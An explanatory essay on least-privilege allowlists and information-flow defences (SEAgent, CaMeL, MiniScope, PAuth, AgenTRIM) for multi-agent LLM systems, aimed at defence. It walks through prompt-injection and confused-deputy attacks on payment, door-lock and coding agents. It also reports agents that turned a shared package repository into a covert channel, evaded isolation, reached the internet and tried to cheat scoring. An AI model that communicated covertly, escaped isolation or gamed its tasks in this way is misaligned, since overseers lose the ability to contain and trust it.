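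Reach also doesn't measure how fast an attack spreads. Jing and colleagues conclude from research on malicious agents that network structure, routing rules and shared memory determine how fast a compromise travels and how hard it is to contain. Reach is most useful for ruling out attack paths. If the payments agent is outside the web reader's reach, an attack on a web page can't get to it over the listed links, however the attack is worded. The minimum cut, which is the smallest set of links whose removal separates two agents, also helps with quarantine during an attack.

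### Fixed lists and lists that agents can change

The search result stays valid only if the list doesn't change while the agents work. If agents can grant one another links, the operator has to consider every list the current one could become. Saltzer and Schroeder's question about O'Hara, who might be able to change who is allowed to modify an entry, is a small case of this.

Suppose the office let agents share their contacts under this rule:

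```
command SHARE(giver, receiver, target)
  if    giver may call receiver
  and   giver may call target
  then  receiver may call target
```

The rule can spread access widely even though agents can only pass on links they have. The orchestrator may call both the web reader and the payments agent, so a single use of the rule gives the web reader a direct link to the payments agent. Repeated use turns the hub-and-spoke office and both eight-link designs into full meshes, which brings the total reach of each eight-link design back to 36.

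This example is still easy to analyse. The rule only adds links, and there can be at most 30, so a program can apply the rule until it adds no more. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, proved that no method can analyse every possible set of rules.

Harrison and colleagues' model starts from an access matrix like Lampson's and a finite set of commands. Each command checks whether the matrix contains certain rights. If it does, the command can add or delete rights, create or destroy subjects (components that act, such as agents), and create or destroy objects. A starting matrix is safe for a given right if no sequence of commands can put that right into a cell that didn't already contain it. They showed that safety is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can determine it correctly for every set of commands and every starting matrix.

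The proof uses an access matrix to simulate a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. Each subject stands for one cell of the tape and "owns" the next subject, which keeps the cells in order. A subject's right over itself records the symbol in its cell. Another right marks the machine's position on the tape and its current state. Each step in the machine's program becomes a command that makes the matching changes to the matrix. When the machine moves past the used part of the tape, the command creates a new subject.

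The right that stands for the machine's final state then appears in the table exactly when the machine reaches that state. No algorithm can predict for every Turing machine whether it will reach its final state, so no algorithm can decide safety for every protection system.

A multi-agent system has the same ingredients if its agents can start new agents and change permissions under flexible enough rules. This does not make any particular system impossible to analyse. Harrison and colleagues stress that a designer may still be able to prove a given system safe. *Foundational Results*, a textbook chapter, mentions one that Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented in the same year, whose security an algorithm can decide in time proportional to the system's size. Harrison and colleagues also found an algorithm for systems in which each command makes only one change, but considered them too restricted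 to be realistic. (Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, correct an error in the proof about how hard that case is.)

If agents can't create new agents, the question becomes decidable because there are only finitely many possible tables, but answering it can still take too long. Each of the office's 30 possible links is either present or absent, which gives $2^{30}$, or about 1.07 billion, possible lists. With ten agents, there are 90 possible links and about $1.2 \times 10^{27}$ lists. Harrison and colleagues proved that safety without creation is "complete in polynomial space", so the time needed probably grows exponentially in the worst case. A fixed list is only one of these possible lists, and searching it takes a fraction of a second.

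The owner of a file can always give others rights to it, so nearly every useful system would fail a literal safety test. Harrison and colleagues therefore recommend leaving out of the test any subject trusted not to pass the right on. Leaving out an orchestrator for this reason would be risky. Its designers may trust it not to share the payments link, but a false error report could lead it to do so.

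The practical remedy is to let only a person, or a program that no agent controls, change the list between runs, and to repeat the search after each change. Delegation is also manageable if it can only narrow permissions, as under EdgeCitadel's scope rule.

### Rules on whole paths

Removing unneeded links cannot stop a hijacked run that uses only links the office needs. A rule about whole paths could permit each link but block a transfer if text from the web had contributed to the request. The enforcement point would have to record the sender, recipient and content of each message during the run.

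Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, built such a system, called SEAgent. They define privilege escalation as any action beyond the minimum needed for the user's request. If $T_q$ is the smallest set of tool calls and messages that fulfils request $q$, then an action $\tau$ is an escalation when

$$\tau \notin T_q.$$

The arguments count as part of the action. If an employee asks the office to pay a bill for 320, a transfer of 480 to the same supplier is an escalation, even though the tool and the payee are correct.

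This is a strict form of least privilege, but a program can't check it because nobody has a list of the necessary actions in advance. Ji and colleagues describe $T_q$ as something only an oracle could supply. SEAgent uses information-flow rules as a substitute.

Ji and colleagues went through every kind of input and action in their model and found five ways to cause an escalation:

- A malicious user puts hostile instructions in a request.
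- A tool returns text that contains hostile instructions.
- An attacker plants hostile text in a database that agents search for background information.
- An agent sends a harmful request to another agent, which becomes a confused deputy.
- An unverified agent from a third party makes a harmful tool call itself.

SEAgent handles malicious users by keeping each user's history and running tasks separate. It covers the other attacks with policies, which refer to labels that somebody has attached to the components beforehand:

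| Component | Label | Possible values |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Object it works on | Local, external, physical |
| Tool | Action | Read, write, execute |
| Tool | Sensitivity | Low, moderate, high |
| Tool or database | Privacy of its output | General, personal |
| Tool, database or agent | Integrity | Trusted, unfiltered |

"Unfiltered" means that nobody has verified the component or its output, so it may contain an attack. With labels, the operator doesn't have to write a policy for every pair of tools. For example, once a new tool for opening doors is labelled as highly sensitive, the policies for sensitive tools apply to it immediately.

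During each request, SEAgent builds a graph of the interactions that have happened so far, unlike the link list $E$, which contains the interactions that are allowed. The graph starts with an arrow from the user to the first agent. A message between agents adds an arrow from the sender to the receiver, and a tool call adds one from the agent to the tool. When a tool or database returns something, SEAgent adds an arrow from it to the agent that received the result.

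Before a tool call goes ahead, SEAgent looks for a path in the graph that matches a policy. A simplified policy could look like this:

```
Goal   deny
Path   tool:$A -> * -> tool:$B
Rule   A.integrity == "UNFILTERED" AND B.sensitivity == "HIGH"
```

In the office, the path runs from the page-fetching tool through the web reader, the orchestrator and the payments agent to the transfer tool. Because the fetching tool is unfiltered and the transfer tool is highly sensitive, the policy blocks the transfer even if the page's wording changed on the way or the request looked reasonable to the orchestrator.

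The same policy blocks every legitimate payment that follows a price check. An operator can configure the policy to prompt the user instead of refusing. The user can then block the action, allow it once, or always allow that pattern, which adds a permanent exception. An employee who pays invoices every day will be tempted to choose the permanent exception. A false invoice can then follow the same path unless another rule checks the payee.

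Ji and colleagues intend the star in the path to cover indirect routes, but their published algorithm compares a pattern only with paths of the same length. One star would therefore match exactly one agent and miss the office's path, which has three agents between the web page and the transfer. Anyone who builds such a system has to make sure that the pattern matches chains of any length.

SEAgent clears the graph and the agents' context after each request. If it kept the graph, a web search in the morning would make an unrelated request in the afternoon look suspicious. If it cleared only the graph, hostile text could remain in an agent's context and take effect later, with no record of it in the graph. Because both are cleared, SEAgent stores earlier requests and results in a separate memory, along with their origins. A language model picks the items that the next request needs, and SEAgent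 puts their origins back into the graph, so text from a web page is still labeled as coming from one.

When no policy matches a call, SEAgent allows it. Its policies are therefore a blocklist of paths, and any harmful path they don't cover stays open. For example, one published policy stops an agent from reading sensitive personal data and mailing it out, but none stops an agent from putting the same data into the address of a web page it fetches, because fetching a page counts as reading. SEAgent therefore works better alongside an allowlist of links and tools than in place of one.

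### SEAgent's results and the comparison with IsolateGPT

Ji and colleagues compared SEAgent with an unprotected agent and with IsolateGPT, an earlier defence that isolates tools from one another. They describe IsolateGPT as having a hub, in which a language model plans the task, and "spokes", each with one tool and its own language model. If a spoke tries to use a tool that is not in the hub's plan, IsolateGPT flags the call as a possible attack.

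They used AgentDojo, the simulated office tasks also used to test Progent, and InjecAgent, which has 80 tools. They added attacks through a poisoned database to InjecAgent. The table gives attack success rates, with a range where the rate differs by type of harm.

| Attack | No defence | IsolateGPT | SEAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, all tasks | 39% | 0.8% | 0% |
| InjecAgent, harmful action | 7–22% | 0% | 0% |
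| InjecAgent, theft of data | 43–46% | 0% | 0% |
| Poisoned database read by the hub | 50–80% | 43–55% | 0% |
| Poisoned database read by a spoke | 50–80% | 3–6% | 0% |

IsolateGPT stopped nearly all the attacks that came through tools, but it did little against a poisoned database that its hub consulted. The hub writes the plan, so an attacker who influences the hub can add a harmful call to the plan, where it no longer looks suspicious. Any enforcement point that takes its rules from a language model has this weakness, because hostile text can mislead the model. Ji and colleagues found that the attacks on spokes succeeded because IsolateGPT sometimes uses an anonymous spoke for the middle steps of a plan and did not check that spoke's permissions closely enough.

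SEAgent's 0% attack success rates mostly confirm that the software applies its rules, assuming the labels are correct. The attacks in these tests lead from an untrusted source to a sensitive tool, or from private data to the mail tool, and the policies forbid exactly those paths. The policies' effect on legitimate tasks is harder to predict and more informative, but for AgentDojo, Ji and colleagues report only the attack results.

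They measured performance on harmless tasks using API-Bank, a set of 214 tasks that a single agent carries out with 52 tools. The next table shows the share of correct tool calls and the share of harmless tasks that the defence wrongly flagged as attacks.

| Tools needed | Correct, no defence | Correct, IsolateGPT | Correct, SEAgent | False denials, IsolateGPT | False denials, SEAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
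| 1 | 70% | 54% | 75% | 5% | 0% |
| 2 | 79% | 37% | 71% | 18% | 0% |
| 3 or more | 63% | 37% | 68% | 6% | 5% |

SEAgent did much better than IsolateGPT and about as well as an unprotected agent. It took 9 to 13 seconds per task, against 22 to 64 for IsolateGPT. But Ji and colleagues had switched off its memory and rewritten each conversation as a single request. In a separate test with the memory on and the original conversations, SEAgent made 68% of calls correctly, against 73% for the unprotected agent. They call the overall difference modest, but on tasks that needed two tools, SEAgent made 50% of calls correctly, against 74% for the unprotected agent.

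The evidence for multi-agent systems is thinner still. Ji and colleagues used one worked example to show that SEAgent can stop a confused deputy. A user installs a third-party search agent with hidden instructions to ask the smart-lock agent to unlock the front door before each search. The smart-lock agent tries to comply, since it has the authority to unlock the door and no reason to reject the request. SEAgent blocks the call because it has labelled the search agent as unverified and the unlocking tool as highly sensitive. The example shows that the method can work across two agents, but not how often it would.

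Ji and colleagues also ran teams of nine and five agents on simulated travel and mortgage tasks. With SEAgent, the teams met 74% of their goals on travel and 63% on mortgages, compared with 72% and 52% without it. Language models simulated the tools, so they left the tools unlabelled and did not enforce the policies. The gains probably come from the memory, which gives each agent a shorter and more relevant history. How often path rules would block legitimate work in a team of agents remains unmeasured.

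### Trusted tools and correct labels

SEAgent assumes that its tools come from a trusted source, so it does not cover the fake maps server from the AgentBound study, which contacts an attacker while appearing to look up places. SEAgent's graph would show an ordinary call to a map-reading tool, but not where the tool's own code sent the data. Defending against such a server requires limits on what a tool's program can access.

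The labels are a weaker point, because somebody has to choose them for every tool and one mistake can open a path. Ji and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 language model label InjecAgent's 80 tools and compared its labels with human ones. They used Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance and equals 1 for a perfect match. Kappa was 0.95 overall but 0.77 for sensitivity, the label that decides whether most of the policies apply.

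In one disagreement, people rated a tool that opens web pages as moderately sensitive because it could lead a user to a phishing site, while the model rated it as low. The policy on unverified agents ignores tools of low sensitivity, so with the model's label, an unverified agent could have sent the user's browser to any site. Ji and colleagues recommend that people review the model's labels. They did this in their own tests, so the 0% attack success rates apply to reviewed labels.

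Labels also stay the same while the system runs. An inbox tool gets one integrity label even though it returns both a colleague's note and a stranger's invoice. If the operator marks the tool as unfiltered, agents can't act on the note, but marking it as trusted lets them act on the invoice too.

SEAgent's only two false denials on API-Bank show the same dilemma. In both, the agent looked something up on Wikipedia and then tried to record health data or book an appointment. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted in real use. But anybody can edit Wikipedia, so trusting it would reopen the path for an attacker who changed the right article. It would be safer to keep it labelled untrusted and add a narrow exception, such as one for bookings the user has confirmed.

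### CaMeL's separation of control and data

CaMeL is designed to stop hostile text from influencing the plan. As Ji and colleagues describe it, one language model plans the sequence of tool calls using only the user's request. A second, quarantined model processes outside text but cannot choose which tools run. In the office, the plan for an invoice would be to read the mail, fetch the price list, compare the figures and make the payment. An instruction in the invoice to add a step would have no effect, because the plan is set before the quarantined model reads the invoice. This protects strongly against control-flow hijacking, but the invoice can still supply the account number for the payment.

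Ji and colleagues demonstrated this weakness in a simulated smart home. The owner asks the system to give their daughter access to the front door and says her ID is in a recent message. CaMeL correctly plans to read the message and then grant access. But an attacker has added text to the message that substitutes another ID, and the system lets the attacker in. Every call is in the plan and in the right order, and only the argument is wrong. The case calls for a separate rule about which sources may supply an ID, and their account mentions none.

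A path policy could block the attack because the message is unfiltered and the door is sensitive, but it would also block the owner's legitimate request. Both methods have the same problem with tasks that depend on a fact from an untrusted source. The remaining option is to check the arguments, for example by comparing the ID with a list of family members.

### Shared storage as a link

The calculations so far assume that the list of links is complete, but the office's list omits the report folder, through which the report writer can pass text to the code runner. In the eight-link designs, text from a hostile page could therefore pass from the web reader to the report writer, through the folder to the code runner, and then to the orchestrator. Both the web reader and the report writer can then reach all six agents again. Total reach returns to 36 in both designs, even though the list has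 not changed.

To account for this, the operator should add a link wherever one agent can leave something that another can find:

$$E' = E \cup \{(u, v) : u \neq v,\ u \text{ can write to some store that } v \text{ can read}\}.$$

Reach calculated from $E'$ includes the folder. SEAgent's graph would leave it out, because it has arrows for calls, results and messages, but none from a tool that writes a file to a tool that later reads it. SEAgent's main policy against hostile text also applies only to external sources, and text from a web page would count as local once an agent had saved it in the report folder.

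An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 showed how much traffic a permitted link can carry. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills with a large number of agents, each in its own environment. The agents had no permitted way to contact one another, but they could all install software from the same internal package repository, and they used it as a message board. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, which evaluates AI models. About 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's data lack a small part of the communication, so the true number of messages is probably somewhat higher.

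If the isolation had worked, each agent's reach would have been 1 and the total 1,200. A store that every agent can read and write adds a link for every ordered pair of agents:

$$1{,}200 \times 1{,}199 = 1{,}438{,}800.$$

This is again a worst case, since no agent read everything on the board. But it shows why shared storage is easy to underestimate. The operator grants each agent access to one ordinary service, yet the number of possible connections between agents grows with the square of the number of agents.

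Minimal permissions on the repository would not have stopped the agents from communicating. METR found that agents could post messages with only the permissions needed to install packages, because their activity left traces in a cache that other agents could see. METR understands that the repository was not designed to isolate its users from one another. An administrator reviewing such agents one at a time would have found no excessive permissions.

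Closing one form of the channel left others open. According to OpenAI's report on the incident, agents began leaving notes for each other in the repository's files in May. They used shared credentials that OpenAI had given them for installing software, and did not need to exploit a flaw. In early July, OpenAI removed the shared credentials from new workloads and restricted the requests that agents could make. Within days, agents were writing messages in folder names instead. Blocking each method as it appears amounts to keeping a blocklist. To remove the link, an operator has to ensure that no agent can see anything another agent does in the service.

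The shared repository also let some agents reach the internet. None of the agents had direct access, but some exploited a previously unknown flaw in the repository to get online. OpenAI concludes that blocking direct access is not enough when agents can reach shared services that have their own connections. A graph of how far an attack can spread should include such services as nodes with outgoing links, even if nobody thinks of them as agents.

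No outside attacker had hijacked these agents. Many of them had tasks that were unintentionally impossible, and they were looking for a way to cheat the scoring. This incident is a clear exception to SEAgent's assumption that agents exceed their authority only when hostile input prompts them to. OpenAI attributes the misbehaviour partly to messages from other agents, along with the impossible tasks and the models' persistence.

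In the office, the operator could give the code runner a separate folder that the report writer cannot write to. This would bring total reach back down to 27 or 23 if the two agents share nothing else. To confirm that they don't, the operator would have to check every service both can use, including caches, logs, calendars, and file names as well as file contents.

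## Who writes the allowlist, and what does a tight one cost?

An allowlist can come from an administrator, the developer of an agent or tool, the user's request, or a program that adds and removes permissions while the agent works. Whoever writes it has to guess which actions a task needs, because nobody knows exactly until the task is under way. For example, an agent may learn from the first file it opens that it needs a second one. The SEAgent paper leaves the set of necessary actions to a hypothetical oracle, which doesn't exist in practice.

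*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives the example of a coding assistant connected to GitHub, which stores code in projects called repositories. With one common type of access token, the assistant can use about 40 tools, 16 of which can change things, in every repository the user can reach. Summarising one repository's open issues (reported problems) takes two read-only tools. A token for reading that repository would be enough, but the next task may be to fix a failing build, which requires writing code, and the one after that may involve a different repository. Any single set of permissions that covers all these tasks gives the assistant more access than it needs for each one.

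### Lists written before the task

The simplest option is a fixed list written by an administrator. People can review it before anything runs, and a program can use it to calculate what each agent can reach. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) proposes a similar review at design time to find dangerous combinations of permissions spread across several of a company's agents.

A tight allowlist takes work to write and keep correct. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) notes that policies must be comprehensive and that a mistake in one can create a vulnerability or break a function. The number of tools is also growing quickly. A study cited by Surapani and colleagues found 177,436 agent tools in public MCP repositories, all created between November 2024 and February 2026. One office uses only a few of these, but somebody has to understand each tool it uses well enough to write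 rules for its arguments.

Developers know their own software better than an administrator does, but they have a reason to ask for too much, since only a missing permission brings complaints. Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, found this in connectors, the add-ons that link ChatGPT and Claude to services such as Gmail. They counted the service functions that each connector's permissions allowed, then calculated how many the narrowest sufficient permissions would allow. Six connectors asked for more than they needed:

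| Connector | Functions allowed | Functions under the narrowest permissions |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Gmail | 50 | 32 |
| ChatGPT, Google Calendar | 12 | 5 |
| ChatGPT, Notion | 32 | 13 |
| ChatGPT, Dropbox | 44 | 25 |
| Claude, Google file storage | 45 | 27 |
| Claude, Notion | 32 | 29 |

As of December 2025, ChatGPT's Gmail and Calendar connectors requested permission to change and delete messages and events, although the interface only supported reading them. The companies may have changed the connectors since.

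A developer's list may also be the only control. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited several agent frameworks and found that they let developers choose an agent's tools but did not, by default, check whether each call was authorised. *The Perils of Agency* (2026) studied 35 people who build agent products and reports that nine had restricted which data their agents could access and which tools they could call.

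### MiniScope: the smallest permissions for a plan

MiniScope calculates permissions from the agent's plan and asks the user to approve them. It relies on OAuth's named permissions, which are also called scopes. Each one allows a group of functions. Once the agent has planned its calls, a solver looks for the cheapest set of scopes that covers them all:

$$\min \sum_{v} \text{cost}(v)\,x_v \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{v \text{ permits } e} x_v \ge 1 \ \text{ for every planned call } e.$$

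Here $x_v$ is 1 if the solver selects scope $v$ and 0 otherwise, and $\text{cost}(v)$ is the number of functions that scope $v$ allows.

Suppose a plan has to list events and read a calendar's settings. Scope A allows listing events and two other functions, scope B allows reading settings and one other, and scope C allows both planned calls and two others. Choosing the narrowest scope for each call would give A and B, which allow three and two functions, a total of five. The solver chooses C, which allows four. Such choices are common in Google Calendar, where 24 of the 37 functions can be reached by more than one route in the permission hierarchy.

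Counting functions is a crude measure of danger. If scope C included deleting the calendar, most people would prefer A and B. The count also ignores which data a function can reach, so MiniScope treats reading a user's own events the same as reading public ones. Zhu and colleagues allow for measures other than the function count but leave the choice to further research. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that the MiniScope paper does not discuss whether the solver's answer is the only best one.

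The user decides whether to allow a scope once, for the session, always, or not at all. Hostile text can change the plan, and so what MiniScope requests, but it cannot grant the permission. In one example, a user has approved reading mail, and a film night invitation contains an instruction to delete the message after replying. The new plan includes a deletion, so MiniScope requests full access to the mailbox. When the user refuses, the task ends and the harmless reply isn't sent either. A user who had already chosen "always allow" for full access would not be asked, and the deletion would go through.

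Zhu and colleagues tested MiniScope on artificial requests for ten real applications, and also asked language models to choose the scopes for the same plans. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the same scopes as MiniScope's solver in 70 to 83% of cases, and two smaller open models did so in 20 to 34%. Some wrong answers were too broad, and others lacked a permission the plan needed. On tasks involving several applications, the agent took 4.9 seconds without any control, 5.2 with MiniScope and 20.5 with a model choosing the scopes. These times exclude the wait for the user's approval, which would usually take longest. The tests did not measure attacks, and MiniScope so far covers only single agents.

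### PAuth: rules derived from the user's request

If a user asks an agent to pay 100 dollars, a fixed limit of 500 dollars still lets it pay 499. In *Beyond OAuth*, Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) designed PAuth so that the user's request authorises only the calls it requires, with the right arguments.

In their example, a user asks an agent to pay a quarter of a Citi credit card balance from a Chase bank account if the balance is over 1,000 dollars. The user signs the text of the request, and the agent forwards it to both banks. A language model at each bank translates the text into a short program. Ordinary code then reduces that program to rules for the calls that this bank should receive. Chase's rule amounts to

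$$\text{transfer}\left(\text{user},\ \text{Citi},\ \tfrac{b}{4}\right) \quad \text{only if } b > 1000,$$

where $b$ is the balance that Citi reports. Citi signs the figure, so the agent can't invent another. If the balance is 1,200, Chase accepts a payment of 300 to Citi. For a payment of 301, or a payment to anyone else, Chase first asks the user.

The banks derive their rules before the agent reads any outside text, and the translating model has no access to the web. A hostile page or email therefore cannot influence the rules unless the user copies its text into the request. But a bank's model could still misread the request. Sharma and colleagues assume the wording is unambiguous and the user has checked it carefully.

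The evaluation of PAuth used 100 harmless tasks and 634 calls with altered arguments, the wrong tool or a skipped condition. PAuth accepted all the harmless tasks without further approval and blocked all the altered calls. When PAuth blocks a call, the server asks the user for approval, so the test shows that PAuth detected every deviation but doesn't show whether a person would have refused the calls.

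PAuth works best when the request determines every argument. If a user asks an agent to send a report to the third address in a contacts file, no rule can predict which address a language model will pick from the file, so the server always asks the user. The agent can avoid this by looking up the address first and putting it in the text the user signs, but the user then has to notice if an attacker has edited the file. The account number on the office's invoice raises the same problem. PAuth also requires every participating service to run a language model and to receive the full text of the task, including parts that concern other services.

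*Authority Is Not a String* (2026) applies a similar idea to coding agents that delegate work. Its system, CapScope, predicts the permissions a task will need before any repository text or tool output is available, and uses the prediction as the limit for the whole task. An agent that starts a sub-agent requests permissions for it within that limit. A hostile file can't raise the limit, but the limit will be too low if a file shows that a legitimate task needs a permission that wasn't predicted.

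### AgenTRIM: a new set of tools at every step

*AgenTRIM* (Betser, Bose and colleagues, 2026) changes which tools an agent can use as the task proceeds. Before deployment, it searches the agent's code for tools and runs each one to confirm what it does. Across 500 test agents, it found 99.7% of the tools and listed none that didn't exist. By default, it then labels tools that only read as low risk and tools that change something as high risk.

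At each step $k$, the agent proposes a set of tools $S_k$. If $L$ and $H$ are the low-risk and high-risk tools, AgenTRIM makes available

$$T_k = \begin{cases} S_k & \text{if } S_k \subseteq H,\\ L & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

If the payments agent proposes to look up the balance and make a transfer in the same step, it can do only the lookup, and the transfer has to wait. But this rule gives little protection from a hijacked agent, which can get the transfer tool by proposing only the transfer. A language model acting as a judge then has to stop the call.

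The judge reads only a short summary of the task's progress, which another model writes from the user's request, the calls so far and their results. This keeps the agent's reasoning away from the judge, but tool results can contain hostile text. An attacker who gets a false statement into the summary, for example that the supplier has confirmed a new account, may be able to mislead the judge.

Betser and colleagues tested AgenTRIM on AgentDojo, which has 97 harmless tasks and 629 versions containing attacks. AgenTRIM lowered the attack success rate, and agents completed more of their legitimate work with it than without it. Removing the judge let more attacks through. The system took about 1.85 times as long as an unprotected agent and cost about twice as much. It also compared well with Progent and CaMeL, but Betser and colleagues took the results for those two systems from their original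 papers, so differences in the test set-ups may explain part of the gap.

### Elastic least privilege: permissions with a price

Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa propose charging agents for the permissions they hold. An agent starts with a small baseline and can temporarily borrow more, within a limit its owner sets. Borrowing uses up a budget that refills slowly. The agent can see the price of each permission and return one early to conserve its budget. If the budget runs out, the agent loses everything it has borrowed.

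Above the prices is a ceiling, a list of combinations that no agent may have in one session. One such combination resembles the lethal trifecta: untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to send information out or change something. The price per minute is

$$\text{price} = \frac{1}{1 - \phi} \sum_g h_g\, w_g,$$

where the sum covers the borrowed permissions. The weight $w_g$ is 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. The factor $h_g$ starts at 1 and rises if the agent has made many recent requests. The fraction $\phi$ is the share of a forbidden combination that the session already contains. With one of the three properties, the multiplier is 1.5, and with two it is 3. The system refuses the third at any price.

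In a simulated task, an agent fixes a failing build in a public repository. It has already read untrusted text, so reading the code costs $1.5 \times 1 = 1.5$ units a minute. Writing to a public repository adds an outside channel, so reading and writing together cost $3 \times (1 + 3) = 12$ units a minute. The agent reads for six minutes to find the fault, then borrows write access as well for six more, when the price of both has risen slightly to 14 units a minute. The total is 93 units. Borrowing both permissions for 20 minutes from the start would have cost 240 units.

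In a simulated attack, a GitHub issue contains instructions for the agent to collect the user's private code and publish it. The ceiling blocks publication because the session already contains untrusted text and private data. The budget runs out after the agent has had access to eight private repositories for 11 to 18 minutes each. The owner receives one question covering 22 more repositories.

Hostile text can waste the budget and trigger questions to the owner, but it cannot change the ceiling, provided that the labels are correct and every credential passes through the program that issues permissions. The budget limits how long an agent holds a permission, which may not help much when copying a secret takes seconds. Both cases are simulations with numbers chosen to illustrate the mechanism, so they are not evidence that it works in practice.

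A follow-up experiment tested whether agents respond to this kind of information. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, gave eight models 544 tasks with six tools each. Three tools were ordinary and three had more power than the task needed. The first call to each ordinary tool failed with a temporary error, and a second call would have worked. Nothing prevented the models from using the powerful tools. The table shows how often four of the models finished the task without one:

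| Model | No help | Privilege shown | Told to use least privilege | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12% | 15% | 30% | 20% |
| GPT-5.2 | 51% | 52% | 69% | 66% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 6% | 14% | 20% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 19% | 22% | 40% | 51% |

Showing each tool's privilege made most models try the ordinary tools first, but many still turned to a powerful one after each ordinary tool had failed once. Qwen3.5-397B used a powerful tool before trying all the ordinary ones in 19% of tasks, down from 38%, yet safe completions barely rose. An instruction to prefer least privilege usually helped more, perhaps because it also told the models to retry at the same level. The experiment had no budget or ceiling, so it tests only the information that elastic least privilege would give the agent.

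### False denials in a 20-call task

A list that is slightly too tight can interrupt a large share of long tasks. Suppose the enforcement point wrongly refuses a legitimate call with probability $p$, and each refusal is independent of the others. The probability that a task with $n$ calls meets at least one false denial is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n.$$

For 20 calls and $p = 0.01$, this is $1 - 0.99^{20} \approx 0.18$, so a 1% error rate per call affects nearly one task in five. A 5% rate affects 64% of tasks. To keep affected tasks below 5%, the error rate per call has to be under about 0.26%, or one call in 390.

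Real denials are not independent, because a missing entry blocks the same call every time. If each task makes 20 calls and 1% of all calls are falsely denied, the share of tasks affected can range from 1%, when every call in those tasks is refused, to 20%, when no task has more than one refusal. An operator therefore needs to count affected tasks as well as refused calls. SEAgent's false-denial figures are already rates per task.

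An affected task may still succeed if the agent finds another permitted way to do it, but it may also fail, or the agent may turn to a more powerful tool. In the experiment on visible privileges, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 20% of the tasks without help. It usually tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the errors. Qwen3-8B used a powerful tool in 8% of tasks when all the tools worked, and in 70% when the ordinary ones first failed. Those failures were temporary faults, so a clear refusal might have a different effect. Still, the results are a reason not to allowlist a powerful substitute alongside a narrow tool that may refuse a call.

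### Unread approvals and permissions that accumulate

MiniScope, PAuth and elastic least privilege all send doubtful cases to a person, so their protection depends on how carefully that person reads. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa cite one company's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission requests. A dangerous request would therefore arrive among many that people were used to approving. The figure doesn't prove that the users were careless, since most of the requests may have been harmless. Sharma and colleagues argue that users can't realistically check a stream of individual calls and will switch on automatic approval.

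The number of questions depends heavily on the design. In MiniScope's simulation of three months of Gmail use, 18% to 60% of requests led to a question, depending on the simulated user's habits. If the office made 500 requests in that time, its staff would answer 90 to 300 questions. When functions were grouped into scopes, a user simulated by a language model answered about a quarter as many questions as it would have if each function had needed separate approval. The simulation involved no real people, so it doesn't measure how many answers would have been careful.

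Choosing "always allow" reduces the interruptions, but the permission stays until the user removes it. When MiniScope calculates what a new task needs, it starts from everything the user has already granted, including these permanent permissions. *CreepScope* (2026) therefore distinguishes correct authorisation of each call from least privilege over a permission's whole life, because an enforcement point can decide every call correctly while the agent keeps permissions it no longer needs.

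Figures from ordinary computing suggest that people rarely clean up such leftovers. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa cite one company's analysis of cloud services, in which accounts used only 1% of their permissions, and another study, in which 99.8% of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows had more permissions than they needed. These figures are not specific to AI agents, but agents often work through the same kinds of accounts.

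PAuth avoids the problem because its rules apply to a single task. Elastic least privilege would remove borrowed permissions automatically. It would also suggest removing baseline permissions an agent hasn't used and adding permissions the agent borrows often. An owner has to approve each addition, but a series of reasonable additions can still produce an agent with far too much authority.

### Fixed lists against adaptive ones

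The advantage of a fixed list is that nothing an agent reads can change it. The same call always gets the same answer, and after an incident an investigator can look up exactly what the agent could do. A supporter of adaptive permissions would reply that the list is predictable but too broad. The office's fixed list has to let the orchestrator reach the payments agent even on days when nobody needs to make a payment.

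The operator could write a separate fixed list for each kind of task. This works if the office has ten kinds of task and staff choose from a menu. If staff type requests in ordinary language, something has to decide which list applies. If a language model chooses the list after reading an invoice, text in the invoice can influence the choice. An ordinary program is harder to manipulate this way but will misclassify unusual requests, which brings back the false denials.

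Adaptive permissions are safer when outside text can't influence the decision. PAuth and CapScope prevent that influence by deciding before the agent has read anything, so the decision can't take account of what the agent finds later. AgenTRIM can adapt to later findings, but it relies on a judge that an attacker may be able to mislead. Asking a person avoids relying on a model that can be persuaded, but it only works if there are few enough questions for the person to read them.

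The two kinds of list can also work together, as in EdgeCitadel, with a fixed outer limit and narrower permissions for each task inside it. In the office, people would set the approved payees, the links and the forbidden combinations, and the employee's request would determine which of those permissions are active. The outer limit should be tightest for transfers, because wrongly denying one usually delays a payment, while wrongly approving one may lose the money. The operator can accept a looser list for the report writer's folders if they contain nothing confidential and no other agent acts on their contents.

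## What happens when a component on the list is compromised?

An allowlist entry identifies a component by its name, key or hash, and the permission stays in force if an attacker later takes over the component. The attacker can then do whatever the entry allows, and the enforcement point is working as designed when it permits those calls. The damage depends on which component the attacker controls. An attacker in control of the payments agent can misuse its bank access within the limits the enforcement point applies. Taking over the enforcement point itself lets the attacker change those limits.

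A protection's trusted computing base is the set of parts that must work correctly for the protection to hold. In the office, the trusted computing base for payments includes the code that checks transfers, the approved-supplier list, the keys that identify callers, the administrator's account and any program that can edit one of these. The web reader is outside it, because the limits on transfers hold even if a hostile page controls the reader.

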